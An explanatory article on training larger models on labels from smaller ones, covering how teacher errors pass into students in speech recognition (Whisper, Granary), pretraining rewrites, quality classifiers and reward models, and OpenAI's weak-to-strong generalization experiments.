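# Training a larger model on labels from a smaller one: what the student inherits and why it can last

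## What does it mean to train a larger model on a smaller model's labels?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers by running the model on examples that each come with a target, called a label, such as the name of what is in a photograph, the transcript of a recording, or a good answer to a question. People or other models can write labels, and developers now often use a small, cheap model to label the training data for a much bigger one. The model that writes the labels is the teacher and the model that learns from them is the student, whatever their sizes.

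A larger model (the student) trained on labels from a smaller one (the teacher) ends up behaving differently from its teacher. If it copied the teacher perfectly, it would be no better, and the developer would have paid for a large model but got a small one's behaviour. Some students become better than their teachers, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization. Many copy some of the teacher's mistakes, and under some conditions a student takes on traits that no reader can find in the labels.

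### How a model learns from labels

For a given input, a classifier computes a probability for each possible answer. Training compares those probabilities with the label, turns the mismatch into a single number (the loss), and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which Rawat, Sadhanala and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Help Goes a Long Way*, define for two sets of probabilities. With p for the label and q for the student's output, summed over the possible answers v, it is

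$$\mathrm{CE}(p, q) = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log q(v)$$

A hard label puts all its probability on one answer. A soft label gives a probability to each. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, explain the difference with a picture of a BMW: a good model will hardly ever take it for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more probable than taking it for a carrot. Put made-up numbers on this. The teacher's soft label is 0.90 BMW, 0.09 garbage truck and 0.01 carrot, and the student's current output is 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. With natural logarithms, the student's loss is

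- on the hard label "BMW": −ln 0.70 ≈ 0.357
- on the soft label: −(0.90 ln 0.70 + 0.09 ln 0.20 + 0.01 ln 0.10) ≈ 0.489

The hard-label loss reaches zero when the student puts all its probability on "BMW", but the soft-label loss cannot go below about 0.358, which it reaches only when the student matches the teacher's three probabilities exactly. If the student moved from there to 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005, its hard-label loss would fall to 0.010 while its soft-label loss would rise to 0.539. Soft labels therefore train the student to match the teacher's uncertainty as well as its top answer.

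Neither sum includes the true label. If the teacher had labelled the BMW a garbage truck, the same arithmetic would have pushed the student towards "garbage truck". Any correction would have to come from other examples or from what the student already knows.

Language models learn in the same way, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In pretraining, the long first stage, the label at each position is the next token in a real text. This is a hard label, and nobody has to write it specially. Pretraining produces a base model, which fine-tuning then trains further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), these examples are prompts with desired answers, and every token of the answer is a hard label.

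A teacher can supply labels during pretraining or fine-tuning. In pretraining, it can give a soft label for each next token, which is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Developers typically combine the loss on these labels, weighted by α, with the ordinary loss on the real text, weighted by 1 − α. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, tried six values of α from 0.2 to 1.0 and found that the best α was lower for weaker teachers. In fine-tuning, the teacher more often generates whole answers, called rollouts, and the student trains on the text without the teacher's probabilities.

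Filtering the teacher's answers before training changes what the student learns from. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) had teachers write several solutions to each mathematics problem, discarded every solution whose final answer disagreed with the known one, and trained students on the rest. The students therefore benefited from the known answers as well as the teacher's reasoning. This is more favourable than training on everything the teacher writes, and results from one setting may not carry over to the other.

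### The usual direction and the reverse

Distillation means training a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs, and the teacher is usually the larger model. Large models are expensive to run for many users, so developers train one and then distill it into a smaller one. Hinton and colleagues, who credit Rich Caruana's group with an earlier version of the idea, tested it on handwritten digits. Their large network, with two hidden layers of 1,200 units, made 67 errors on the test set, while a smaller one with two layers of 800 units made 146. When they also trained the small network to match the large one's soft labels, it made 74.

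Training a larger model on a smaller one's labels owes as much to pseudo-labelling as to distillation. In pseudo-labelling, a model's own outputs serve as labels for unlabelled data. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, had a network label images during its own training, treating the most probable class as the true one. With 600 human-labelled digits to start from, this cut the error rate from 8.57% to 5.03%. The teacher and student were the same network. Two years later, distillation used a large network to teach a separate, smaller one. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* (2019) reversed these roles to test whether a weak model could teach a stronger one, and called this "Reversed Knowledge Distillation". The same year, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, made an "equal-or-larger" student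 part of their method. Their first teacher, with 66 million parameters, labelled images from a pool of 300 million for a student with 480 million parameters. That student then taught a new model of its own size, and they repeated this step once more. The last model scored 88.4% on the ImageNet benchmark, against 85.5% for the same architecture without the method. Only the first of the three rounds went from small to large, and the students also trained on human-labelled images and distorted inputs, so the final score can't be credited to the small teacher alone. *Late-to-Early Training* (2026) later covered language models, with students of up to 7 billion parameters, some of them ten times the size of their teacher.

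Developers often choose a smaller teacher because they have no alternative. Human solutions are slow and expensive to collect, as Bansal and colleagues point out, and a company building its largest model so far has no larger one to learn from. Lu and Liu note that the best available teacher for a frontier model is often the previous generation.

Another reason to use a smaller model's labels is that they take less compute to generate. Generating a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so with the same compute, a model with 9 billion parameters can write three solutions for every one from a model with 27 billion. Bansal and colleagues compared models of these two sizes. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the smaller model's three attempts together solved 11% more of the problems than the larger model's single attempt, although more of the smaller model's solutions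 reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. The larger model then learned more from the smaller model's solutions than from its own.

For some tasks, a larger teacher doesn't produce a better student. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had models of several sizes rewrite web pages into mathematics problems with worked solutions, then pretrained students on an equal mix of the rewrites and ordinary web text. A student with 6.2 billion parameters averaged 16.85 across their benchmarks with a 1-billion-parameter teacher and 16.69 with a 27-billion-parameter one, but a 270-million-parameter teacher was too small and lowered the score to 14.39. The dataset they built on these findings cost up to 30 times less to generate than earlier ones. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) similarly found that text from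 a 70-billion-parameter model was no better for pretraining than text from an 8-billion-parameter one. In both studies the source page supplies most of the content and the teacher only rephrases it, which is probably easier than answering questions from scratch.

Finally, a small teacher can shorten training. Rawat and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to supply soft labels early in the pretraining of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, then switched to ordinary training on real text. The larger model beat a conventionally trained model of the same size on a range of benchmarks after less than 70% as many training steps, which cut training time by about 28%.

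### Larger is not the same as stronger

A "larger" model has more parameters, while a "stronger" one does better at the task in question. Larger models are usually stronger, but a small model trained for long enough can outperform a big one that saw little data. Among the 24 teachers Lu and Liu trained, a 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.2% on 15 benchmarks after 300 billion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on only 10 billion tokens averaged 39.4% and was also worse at predicting text.

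If that 1.7-billion-parameter model labelled data for that 8-billion one, the setup would be both small-to-large and strong-to-weak, so it would not be surprising if the student improved. A teacher the same size as its student can also be much weaker, if its training stopped early. An experiment on weak teachers may therefore involve no difference in size, and its results apply to small teachers only to the extent that their weakness matters, rather than their size itself.

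Model size has also become harder to state. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a routing mechanism that sends each token through only a few of them. It therefore has two parameter counts, the total and the number active for any one token. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Its *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones. Each token goes through 16 of the model's 896 routed experts, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

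A mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts, the total and the number active for each token. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither reliably predicts performance. The paper compares a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters to a dense model with 6.1 billion. Trained on the same trillion tokens, the two performed about equally well. If the first model labelled data for the second, the teacher would be nearly three times the student's size by total parameters and about a seventh of its size by active parameters, though the two would be about equally capable.

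Ranking models by running cost gives yet another order. By a rule of thumb from the research group Epoch AI, a model that uses one expert in eight costs about as much to run on short texts as a dense model with half its total parameters. The active count is not fully standard either, and Raschka, who writes on the design of language models, advises checking whether a published figure includes parts such as the shared experts and the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers). The word "larger" is clear for dense models from one family, but if either model is a mixture of experts, it means little unless the writer says which count is meant.

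### Random and systematic error

A teacher's accuracy is only half of what one needs to know about its mistakes. The other half is whether they follow a pattern.

Suppose a small speech model, the teacher, transcribes a thousand phone recordings in which the caller says "fifteen", and gets a tenth of them wrong. A larger student model then trains on these labels. If the errors fall on random recordings and the teacher writes an arbitrary number each time, the student's loss is lowest when it gives "fifteen" a probability of about 0.9. Its top answer is then still right, so it ends up more accurate than the labels it learned from. If the errors instead fall on the calls with a bad line, and the teacher writes "fifty" every time, the student can lower its loss by learning that "fifteen" on a bad line is "fifty". More data of the same kind will only reinforce this mistake.

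A model's labelling errors are mostly systematic. *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection* (2026) explains that a fixed teacher that always takes its most probable answer gives the same input the same label every time, so its errors add no random noise. In one of the paper's image experiments, the best mix for a simple linear student was eight teacher-labelled images for each real one when the teacher was 88.9% accurate, but slightly less than one to one when it was 83.6% accurate. The experiment varied the teacher's accuracy, not the relative size of the models, but it shows how quickly extra labels can stop being useful as the teacher's accuracy falls.

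There are two qualifications. First, developers often sample a teacher's written answers with some randomness, which puts back part of the noise. Second, a perfectly repeatable error is effectively random to a student if it depends on the input in a way too complicated to learn from a realistic amount of data.

### Three senses of "persistent"

To know whether a student has inherited a mistake or habit from its teacher's labels, we have to compare it with the same student trained without those labels or on another teacher's labels. Calling the inheritance persistent can mean three different things.

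The effect can persist even when a larger, more capable student is trained on the same labels, and the larger student can also lose more than a smaller one. In *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), training on a small network's labels hurt wider image networks more than narrow ones.

The effect can persist *through further training*, when the developer continues training the same student on other data, such as answers written by people. It is stored in the student's parameters, and the later training either overwrites it or leaves it in place.

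A habit can also persist *across generations*, into the developer's next model. If that model starts from fresh parameters, it inherits nothing through the old weights, but it can still inherit the habit through data, either because the old labels remain in the training set or because the old student has become the teacher. So a habit that further training removed from one model may reappear in the next if nobody removed the labels that caused it. Starting again with new data may also remove a habit that no amount of further training could.

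## Where is this done, and what have the labels left behind?

Developers use models to transcribe speech, caption pictures, translate sentences, choose and rewrite web pages, and grade other models' answers, and then train another model on the results. Speech recognition has an unusually good public record of this practice, probably because there are many recordings but few careful transcripts. One speech recognition developer worked to remove machine-made labels from its data and later added four million hours of machine-labeled audio.

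### Whisper, before and after

Whisper is OpenAI's family of speech recognisers, with 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters. To train the first version, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*) collected 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. Many of the transcripts turned out to be the output of older speech recognisers. Translation research had already found that training on a mix of human and machine text can make a system much worse, and the team didn't want Whisper to learn what they called "transcript-ese".

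Older speech recognisers tended to leave out features that are hard to infer from sound alone, such as commas, question marks, paragraph breaks and capitalisation. A transcript written entirely in capitals very likely came from a machine, so the team's filters deleted it. After training a first model, the team sorted the data sources by error rate and size, inspected the worst ones by hand, and found machine captions that the filters had missed.

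In *OLMoASR*, Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) give some idea of how much harm those transcripts would have done. They rebuilt a Whisper-style recogniser from public data and trained 39-million-parameter versions of it on about two million hours of English audio, filtered in several ways. They scored each version by its average word error rate over 14 benchmarks. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

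| What the filter removed | Data kept | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond non-English pairs | 100% | 37.2% |
| Transcripts mostly in capitals or mostly in lower case | 68.0% | 32.4% |
| Transcripts with repeated lines | 60.1% | 22.7% |
| Repeated lines, and transcripts mostly in capitals | 56.7% | 21.9% |
| Transcripts that differed too much from a machine transcript of the same audio | 45.2% | 20.7% |

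Nobody knows which recognisers wrote the original transcripts, or how large they were, so these figures can't show how a small teacher affects a larger student. The figures also mix the effects of wrong labels and machine style. Repeated lines are common in machine transcripts, but they also misalign the text with the audio, so filtering them out removes labels that are simply wrong. The filter on capitals comes closer to testing the effect of machine style, and it made a difference of 4.8 points. The most effective filter in the table relied on machine transcripts, which were good enough to expose bad labels, whatever faults they had as labels themselves.

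OpenAI later changed its approach and trained Whisper large-v3 partly on transcripts from its predecessor, large-v2. According to OpenAI's model card, the training data was one million hours of audio with transcripts of mixed quality and four million hours that large-v2 had transcribed. The two models have the same size, 1.55 billion parameters, and nearly the same design. Large-v3 makes 10% to 20% fewer errors than large-v2 across a wide variety of languages. But it also had far more audio to learn from and a finer representation of the sound (128 frequency bands instead of 80), so the improvement can't all be due to large-v2's labels.

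The student, large-v3, still shares large-v2's fault of writing words when nobody is speaking. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested both models on clips without speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. On 42 clips of room tone, large-v2 wrote words 85.7% of the time and large-v3 61.9%. On 600 clips of music, the rates were nearly the same, at 98.7% and 97.0%. If a stray full stop counts as output, both models wrote something on every clip. Large-v3 did get better at transcribing actual speech, with an error rate of 3.5% on LibriSpeech, a standard test of read English, compared with 4.5% for large-v2.

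Large-v3 may have picked up this habit from large-v2's transcripts, but the comparison doesn't include a large-v3 trained without them, which would be needed to tell. Both models learned partly from web captions, which could have taught each of them the same habit. Both also have the same type of decoder, the part that writes the text. Zolkepli points out that this decoder is in effect a language model, and that it writes something fluent when the audio gives it no useful information.

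### What a filter can't teach

Other companies now train speech recognisers on Whisper's transcripts, and their developers know that Whisper invents text. For example, *Granary* (Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a public NVIDIA corpus that began as about 1.06 million hours of audio in 25 European languages. NVIDIA's team transcribed most of it with Whisper large-v3 and kept 643,000 hours. Their filters dropped any clip whose transcript contained repeated word sequences, implausibly long words, or a phrase from a list of Whisper's usual inventions. The French list includes "Sous-titrage Société Radio-Canada", a subtitling credit.

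The test student was a model with 120 million parameters, about a thirteenth of Whisper's size. It did slightly better when trained on 14,000 hours of this data than on 23,500 hours from an earlier set that Whisper had also labelled. Its average word error rate on a public leaderboard's tests was 12.57%, compared with 12.68% for the earlier set. Stricter filtering made up for having about 40% less data. Here the teacher was larger than the student, and the test didn't measure what the student does when nobody is speaking.

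Zolkepli thinks the student will invent text there too. Filters remove the clips on which Whisper went wrong, so the student is never trained on a stretch of music paired with an empty transcript. It learns Whisper's behaviour on clean speech, but not to output nothing when there is no speech. Most speech corpora contain little non-speech audio even before filtering, because their segments are cut to fit the speech. Zolkepli found hallucinations in 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, a corpus of podcasts and YouTube audio cut in this way, and in 54.70% of clips from AudioSet, which also comes from YouTube but is not cut to fit the speech.

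The argument is plausible, but Zolkepli didn't test it by comparing students trained on filtered and unfiltered Whisper labels. A lack of silent examples also can't be the whole explanation, because Whisper's own training data included some segments with no speech, though fewer than occur naturally, and Whisper still invents text.

The NVIDIA corpus may also contain a real small-to-large case. Koluguri and colleagues used Parakeet, a recogniser with 110 million parameters, to split about 60,000 hours of English audio, and found that its output made a second pass with Whisper unnecessary. Parakeet's own transcripts therefore seem to have gone into the corpus. NVIDIA later trained Canary-1B-v2, which is roughly nine times Parakeet's size, on this corpus. The effect of those 60,000 hours on Canary is unknown. Measuring it would require knowing which model produced each transcript and retraining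 without Parakeet's transcripts.

### Accents

A teacher's mistakes on real speech are harder to tell apart from the student's own than text invented over silence. *Pseudo2Real* (Lin, Li Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to separate the two. The study used two Whisper models, with 39 million and 244 million parameters, and recordings of English in ten African accents. In the main experiments each model was its own teacher, so teacher and student were the same size.

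They split the accents into two groups of five. For the source group they had human transcripts, and for the target group they had only the model's own. They then trained two copies of the same model on the source recordings, one copy on the human transcripts and the other on the model's. The copies started from the same parameters and received the same audio, so the difference between them comes from the labels:

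$$\tau = \theta_{\text{source}}^{\text{human}} - \theta_{\text{source}}^{\text{machine}}$$

Here θ stands for all of a model's parameters. Next they trained a third copy on machine transcripts of the target accents, and added the difference to it, scaled by a factor λ between 0.1 and 1:

$$\theta_{\text{target}}^{\text{corrected}} = \theta_{\text{target}}^{\text{machine}} + \lambda\tau$$

A correction learned on Igbo and Swahili speakers also helped with Yoruba and Afrikaans speakers, especially with the smaller model, which shouldn't happen if the machine's errors were random or peculiar to each accent. The smaller model began with an average word error rate of 106.5% (extra words count as errors, so the rate can exceed 100%). Training on its own transcripts lowered that to 89.3%, and the correction lowered it to 57.7%. For the larger model, the corresponding rates were 54.9%, 47.2% and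 45.0%.

Lin and colleagues also tried the usual remedy of discarding transcripts that the teacher gave a low probability. This barely changed the smaller model's result (88.7%) and made the larger model's worse (48.8%), as one would expect if many of the errors were in transcripts that the teacher gave a high probability.

The smaller model's improvement can't all come from undoing label errors, though. Its corrected version did better than a version trained on human transcripts of the target accents, which scored 62.6%, and undoing the errors could at best have matched that. The larger model gained far less, but each model was its own teacher, so the larger one also started with better labels. The experiment shows that errors in machine labels follow a pattern that crosses accents, but it doesn't show that a bigger student would be less affected by them.

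### Recognisers with many teachers

The newest speech recognisers learn from more machine transcripts than people could feasibly check. Alibaba's *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters whose audio encoder, the part that processes sound, learned from about 40 million hours of machine-labelled speech. Developers now often combine several teachers. In Tencent's *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026), several recognisers transcribe each recording independently, and a voting procedure merges their transcripts.

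Voting works well on errors that the recognisers don't share. Suppose three recognisers each get 10% of words wrong, independently of one another. The chance that at least two are wrong about the same word is

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

If three labelers each mislabel 10% of words and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on at most 2.8% of words. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong on 10%, and their agreement makes the labels look more trustworthy than they are.

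There is some reason to doubt that these recognisers are independent, because some of them share a teacher. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes an audio encoder with three teachers, one of which was Whisper large-v3. The *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025), from Moonshot AI, describes using large-v3 as the teacher for English. Large-v3 had itself learned from the labels of large-v2, a 2022 model, so the Qwen recogniser of October 2026 is two steps of labelling away from large-v2. No one has shown whether any of large-v2's habits were passed on that far.

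In fine-tuning, Tencent's system then trains on its own labels, with the best version from each round transcribing the data for the next. *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* credits this with steadily improving the labels. The finished system had the lowest overall error rates among those compared on public Mandarin, English and Cantonese tests. On accented English it did slightly worse than its preview version, with an error rate of 15.27% against 14.75%. The report doesn't attribute this to the labels, and too much changed between the two versions to assume they were the cause.

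Some labels contain errors that can be predicted from how the labels were made. Moonshot's Mandarin teacher, a model called Paraformer-Zh, doesn't produce punctuation. The *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* says the developers added a comma for a gap of between half a second and a second, and a full stop for a longer one. A speaker who pauses for more than a second to think in the middle of a sentence therefore gets a full stop there. A student of any size could learn this systematic error, because the pause is in the audio and the rule never varies.

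### Translation

Translation leaves marks on a text, such as word order carried over from the original language or a narrower choice of words. These marks are called translationese, a term used long before speech researchers coined "transcript-ese" for a similar kind of trace. Whether a student learns to write translationese depends on whether the machine-generated text is the input or the output in its training pairs.

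Back-translation puts the machine-made text on the input side. To train a student to translate from German into English, a developer takes real English sentences, has a model translate them into German, and trains the student to recover the original English. The student's input is machine-made, but people wrote all the English it is trained to produce. Training on real German paired with machine-made English would instead teach the student to produce translationese.

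NVIDIA's corpus uses that reverse arrangement. Koluguri and colleagues gave the transcripts to EuroLLM-9B, a nine-billion-parameter language model, and kept its English translations for about 351,000 hours of speech. Since most of those transcripts came from Whisper, an error can pass through two teachers. If Whisper writes "fifty" for "fifteen", even an accurate translation by EuroLLM will contain the wrong number.

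The choice of translator also shows that a model's general ranking is a poor guide to how good a teacher it will be. Alma-13B-R, a larger model that did impressively on standard translation tests, did much worse on speech transcripts. Qwen-2.5-7B invented content. Even the chosen model invented a small but persistent share of its translations, which further filters had to catch. That model has nine billion parameters, about nine times as many as Canary-1B-v2, so this is large-to-small training, and we can't learn from it whether a bigger student would avoid picking up the translationese.

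### Rewriting the web

Text pretraining offers the best evidence on small teachers and larger students, because researchers have varied both sizes at once. In the rephrasing experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, teachers above 1 billion parameters brought little further benefit, even to the smaller students. A student with 2.9 billion parameters scored 13.80 with a 270-million-parameter teacher, 15.97 with a 1-billion one, 16.40 with a 12-billion one and 15.72 with a 27-billion one. Scores varied by 0.16 to 0.49 when the researchers repeated runs with different random seeds. The drop with the 270-million-parameter teacher is well outside that range, but most of the differences among the larger teachers are hard to tell from noise.

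Harder rewriting needs a larger teacher. One prompt asked the teacher to analyse the page, plan, and then rewrite it in the original author's voice. With that prompt, a student of 1.2 billion parameters scored 13.29 with a teacher of 270 million parameters, 13.72 with one of 1 billion, and 14.58 with one of 4 billion.

*BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025), from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, also found that the rephraser's size stops mattering early, but nearer to 3 billion parameters than to the 1 billion in the previous study. Its students scored 45.5% without any rephrased text, and 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2% with rephrasers of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The students had about 1 billion parameters, so every teacher was at least as large as its student.

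Being better at other tasks doesn't seem to make a model a better rephraser either. Among four teachers of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the one with the lowest benchmark score, OLMo-2-7B, produced the best training data. The benefit was smaller when the teacher had to supply new content. An 8-billion-parameter model that continued web documents instead of rephrasing them raised the student's score by only 0.7 points over repeating the same documents twice.

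Niklaus and colleagues needed relatively little compute to build their dataset because they used a small model. SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, wrote the dataset's 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU hours. An earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens, written by a 70-billion-parameter model, took roughly 352,000 GPU hours.

Students with 1.2 billion parameters that trained on SmolLM2's rewrites did better on factual questions and reading comprehension, but worse on tests of everyday common sense. A student trained on pages rewritten as tables scored 7.66 on HellaSwag, a test of picking the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, while one trained on DCLM, a good web dataset, scored 9.25. Mixing in ordinary web text recovers some of the lost performance. Students trained only on rewritten tutorials averaged 12.32 across all the tests, and those trained on half tutorials and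 half web pages averaged 14.30.

Another mark a teacher can leave is uniformity in the training data. Niklaus and colleagues compared 1,000 mathematics rewrites from each of two 1.7-billion-parameter models, SmolLM2 and Qwen3. All of Qwen3's rewrites had a separate problem and solution, as the prompt required, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. But 115 of Qwen3's rewrites opened with identical text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. Students learned more from SmolLM2's data. Niklaus and colleagues call the sameness "template collapse" and blame it for the gap. That explanation is reasonable but not proven, since SmolLM2 had also been trained specifically in rewriting.

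All of these students trained on only about 21 billion tokens. In longer runs, uniformity seems to hurt more. Maini and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion parameters, the largest on as many as 180 billion tokens. Rewriting pages as questions and answers helped early, but the gain leveled off, most clearly in the larger models, while a varied mix of styles kept helping. A student can apparently learn a single format quickly and then get little more from it.

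### Labels that choose or score

Sometimes the teacher only judges existing text, and the student inherits the teacher's preferences because those judgments affect which text goes into the training data.

A common tool for this is a quality classifier, a model that scores web pages so that developers can keep the best. The one behind the FineWeb-Edu dataset rates pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, based on ratings from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Niklaus and colleagues trained students of 1.2 billion parameters on pages with different scores. The scores clearly reflected something useful, because students trained on pages rated 4 or 5 averaged 11.82, while those trained on pages rated 0 or 1 averaged 8.83.

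The classifier also gave low ratings to pages with useful content. Replacing half of the top-rated pages with rewritten versions of the bottom-rated ones raised the score from 11.82 to 12.99. Some of that gain must come from the rewriting, but the rewriting depended on useful material in pages that a developer following the classifier would have deleted.

Speech developers use recognisers as judges in a similar way. For one stage of training, the pipeline in the *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* transcribes the data again with another recogniser, VibeVoice, and drops any recording whose two transcripts differ by more than 30%. The second transcript is used only for this check, never as a label. The filter should remove a lot of bad data, but it is also likely to remove recordings of unusual accents, whose transcripts differ because the speech is hard to recognise. It also misses any error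 that both recognisers make.

After pretraining, developers use a reward model to predict how highly people would rate the student's answers, then train the student towards answers with high predicted ratings. The reward model can be much smaller than the student because it only has to produce a score. The student writes every answer itself, so it can't copy the reward model's phrasing, but it can still pick up the reward model's biases. If a small reward model gives slightly higher scores to answers with bulleted lists, whether or not the lists help, the student will drift towards lists, and a more capable student may well find such a weakness faster. The lists will look like the student's own choice, because no sentence in the data can be traced to the reward model.

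## Can the student become better than the model that labelled its data?

The student can become better than its teacher, and in most published experiments it does, by a margin that depends on the task. Beating the teacher is sometimes easy, because many large models are already better than the teacher before training on its labels.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) ran the standard experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They had no such systems to test, so they used a small model in place of the people and a large one in place of the future system.

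### Three training runs

For each task, Burns and colleagues

1. fine-tuned a small base model on true labels from half of a dataset, which made it the teacher, and had it label the other half
2. fine-tuned a large base model, the student, on the teacher's labels
3. fine-tuned a fresh copy of the large model on true labels, to find the best score it could reach (the ceiling).

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family. OpenAI doesn't give their absolute sizes, but says the largest took about ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest.

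The result is a single number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that does as well as it would have with true labels has a PGR of 1.

In a side experiment on photographs, two students became more accurate than the teacher that labelled their data. The teacher, a 2012 image classifier called AlexNet, got 56.6% of the test images right. A ResNet-50 student scored 60.7% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% when trained on true labels. A vision transformer called ViT-B/8 scored 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with true ones.

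$$\mathrm{PGR}_{\text{ResNet}} = \frac{60.7 - 56.6}{63.7 - 56.6} \approx 0.58 \qquad \mathrm{PGR}_{\text{ViT}} = \frac{64.2 - 56.6}{74.9 - 56.6} \approx 0.42$$

The transformer beat its teacher by almost twice as many points but has the lower PGR, because it had further to go. So a PGR that falls as students grow doesn't have to mean that the larger students scored worse. (AlexNet, with about 60 million parameters, is also larger than the ResNet-50, which has about 25 million. Only the transformer, with about 85 million, makes this a small-to-large case.)

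The experiment measures how much a student can learn from flawed labels when it has no better ones. It isn't a training method for developers to follow, because anyone who had true labels for half of a dataset would train the large model on them directly, and would probably get close to the ceiling.

### Results by task

Language tasks gave the best results. Burns and colleagues made yes-or-no questions from 22 standard datasets on topics such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of tweets. Even with the weakest teachers, students recovered more than 20% of the gap, and the largest students often recovered more than half. PGR rose with the size of both the student and the teacher.

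In chess, the models had to name the best next move in a puzzle. PGR was close to zero for the smallest teachers and could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size. For a given teacher, PGR was lower for larger students. Some students with much weaker teachers did worse than the same models without fine-tuning on puzzles. The pretraining data included chess games, so these students already had some skill, and training on the teacher's moves seems to have reduced it.

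The third task was reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two ChatGPT answers a human rater preferred. Students typically recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the teacher was not much smaller than the student.

Burns and colleagues leave open why the results differ between tasks. They explain that students can beat their teachers because a large model has already learned a good deal about the task in pretraining, so the labels only have to draw that knowledge out. This explanation would fit the sentiment of tweets, which a large model can nearly judge unaided, better than human raters' preferences, which depend partly on the raters' instructions.

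All these figures come from plain training on the teacher's labels. Changes to the method helped on some tasks, but none of those tested worked on every task. On the language tasks, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, adding a loss term that favours the student's own confident answers raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. In chess, using models of intermediate size, each labelling data for the next, improved the results.

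### Two reasons for caution

Burns and colleagues warn that their setup may be easier than the problem it models. Their first concern, which they call imitation saliency, is that a future model trained on enormous amounts of human writing will be very good at predicting what a person would say, so it may easily learn to copy a human supervisor, including the supervisor's mistakes. Their students had no comparable training in imitating small models. To test the effect of easy imitation, they put the teacher's answer in every prompt. Average PGR on the language tasks fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

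The second concern is pretraining leakage. The students' pretraining text probably contained people's answers to similar questions, so the skill was already there in a form that the labels could easily draw out. A superhuman skill, by contrast, may never appear in any text. The photograph experiment partly addresses this concern, because its students were pretrained on unlabelled images alone and still recovered about half of the gap.

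Leakage matters little to a developer who uses a small model to label data for a larger one today, since having already read the answers helps the larger model. Imitation is a bigger worry than it was in 2023, because the web now holds a great deal of text written by language models. A base model trained on that text may have learned how such models write and what mistakes they make.

### Open models

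The research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiment with models that anyone can download. A Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters labelled data for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. PGR was positive on 21 of the 25 datasets. On the other four, every model was almost perfect, which left nothing to measure. Teacher and student came from different developers, so the effect doesn't require them to share a design or pretraining data. EleutherAI also tried to raise PGR, but mostly failed, with methods such as having the trained student relabel the data for a fresh copy of itself, or dropping the labels that looked most doubtful.

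The gains can be much smaller when the kind of data changes from one stage to the next. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports a text-classification test in which a 1-billion-parameter Llama teacher scored 68.2%, its 8-billion-parameter student 68.6% and the ceiling 72.2%, a PGR of about 11%. For Qwen models of 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, the PGR was about 30%. Small differences between such figures mean little, because with only four points between teacher and ceiling, a half-point change in the student's score would move its PGR by more than 12 percentage points.

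Evidence on size is also hard to interpret in alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as people want. Using its own training method, *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found bigger gains when the teacher and student were closer in size, but in the best case it cites, both have 7 billion parameters. It also attributes bigger gains to larger students, because a 3-billion-parameter teacher with a 7-billion-parameter student did better than a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher with a 3-billion-parameter student. But the teacher was larger too, so either change could explain the result.

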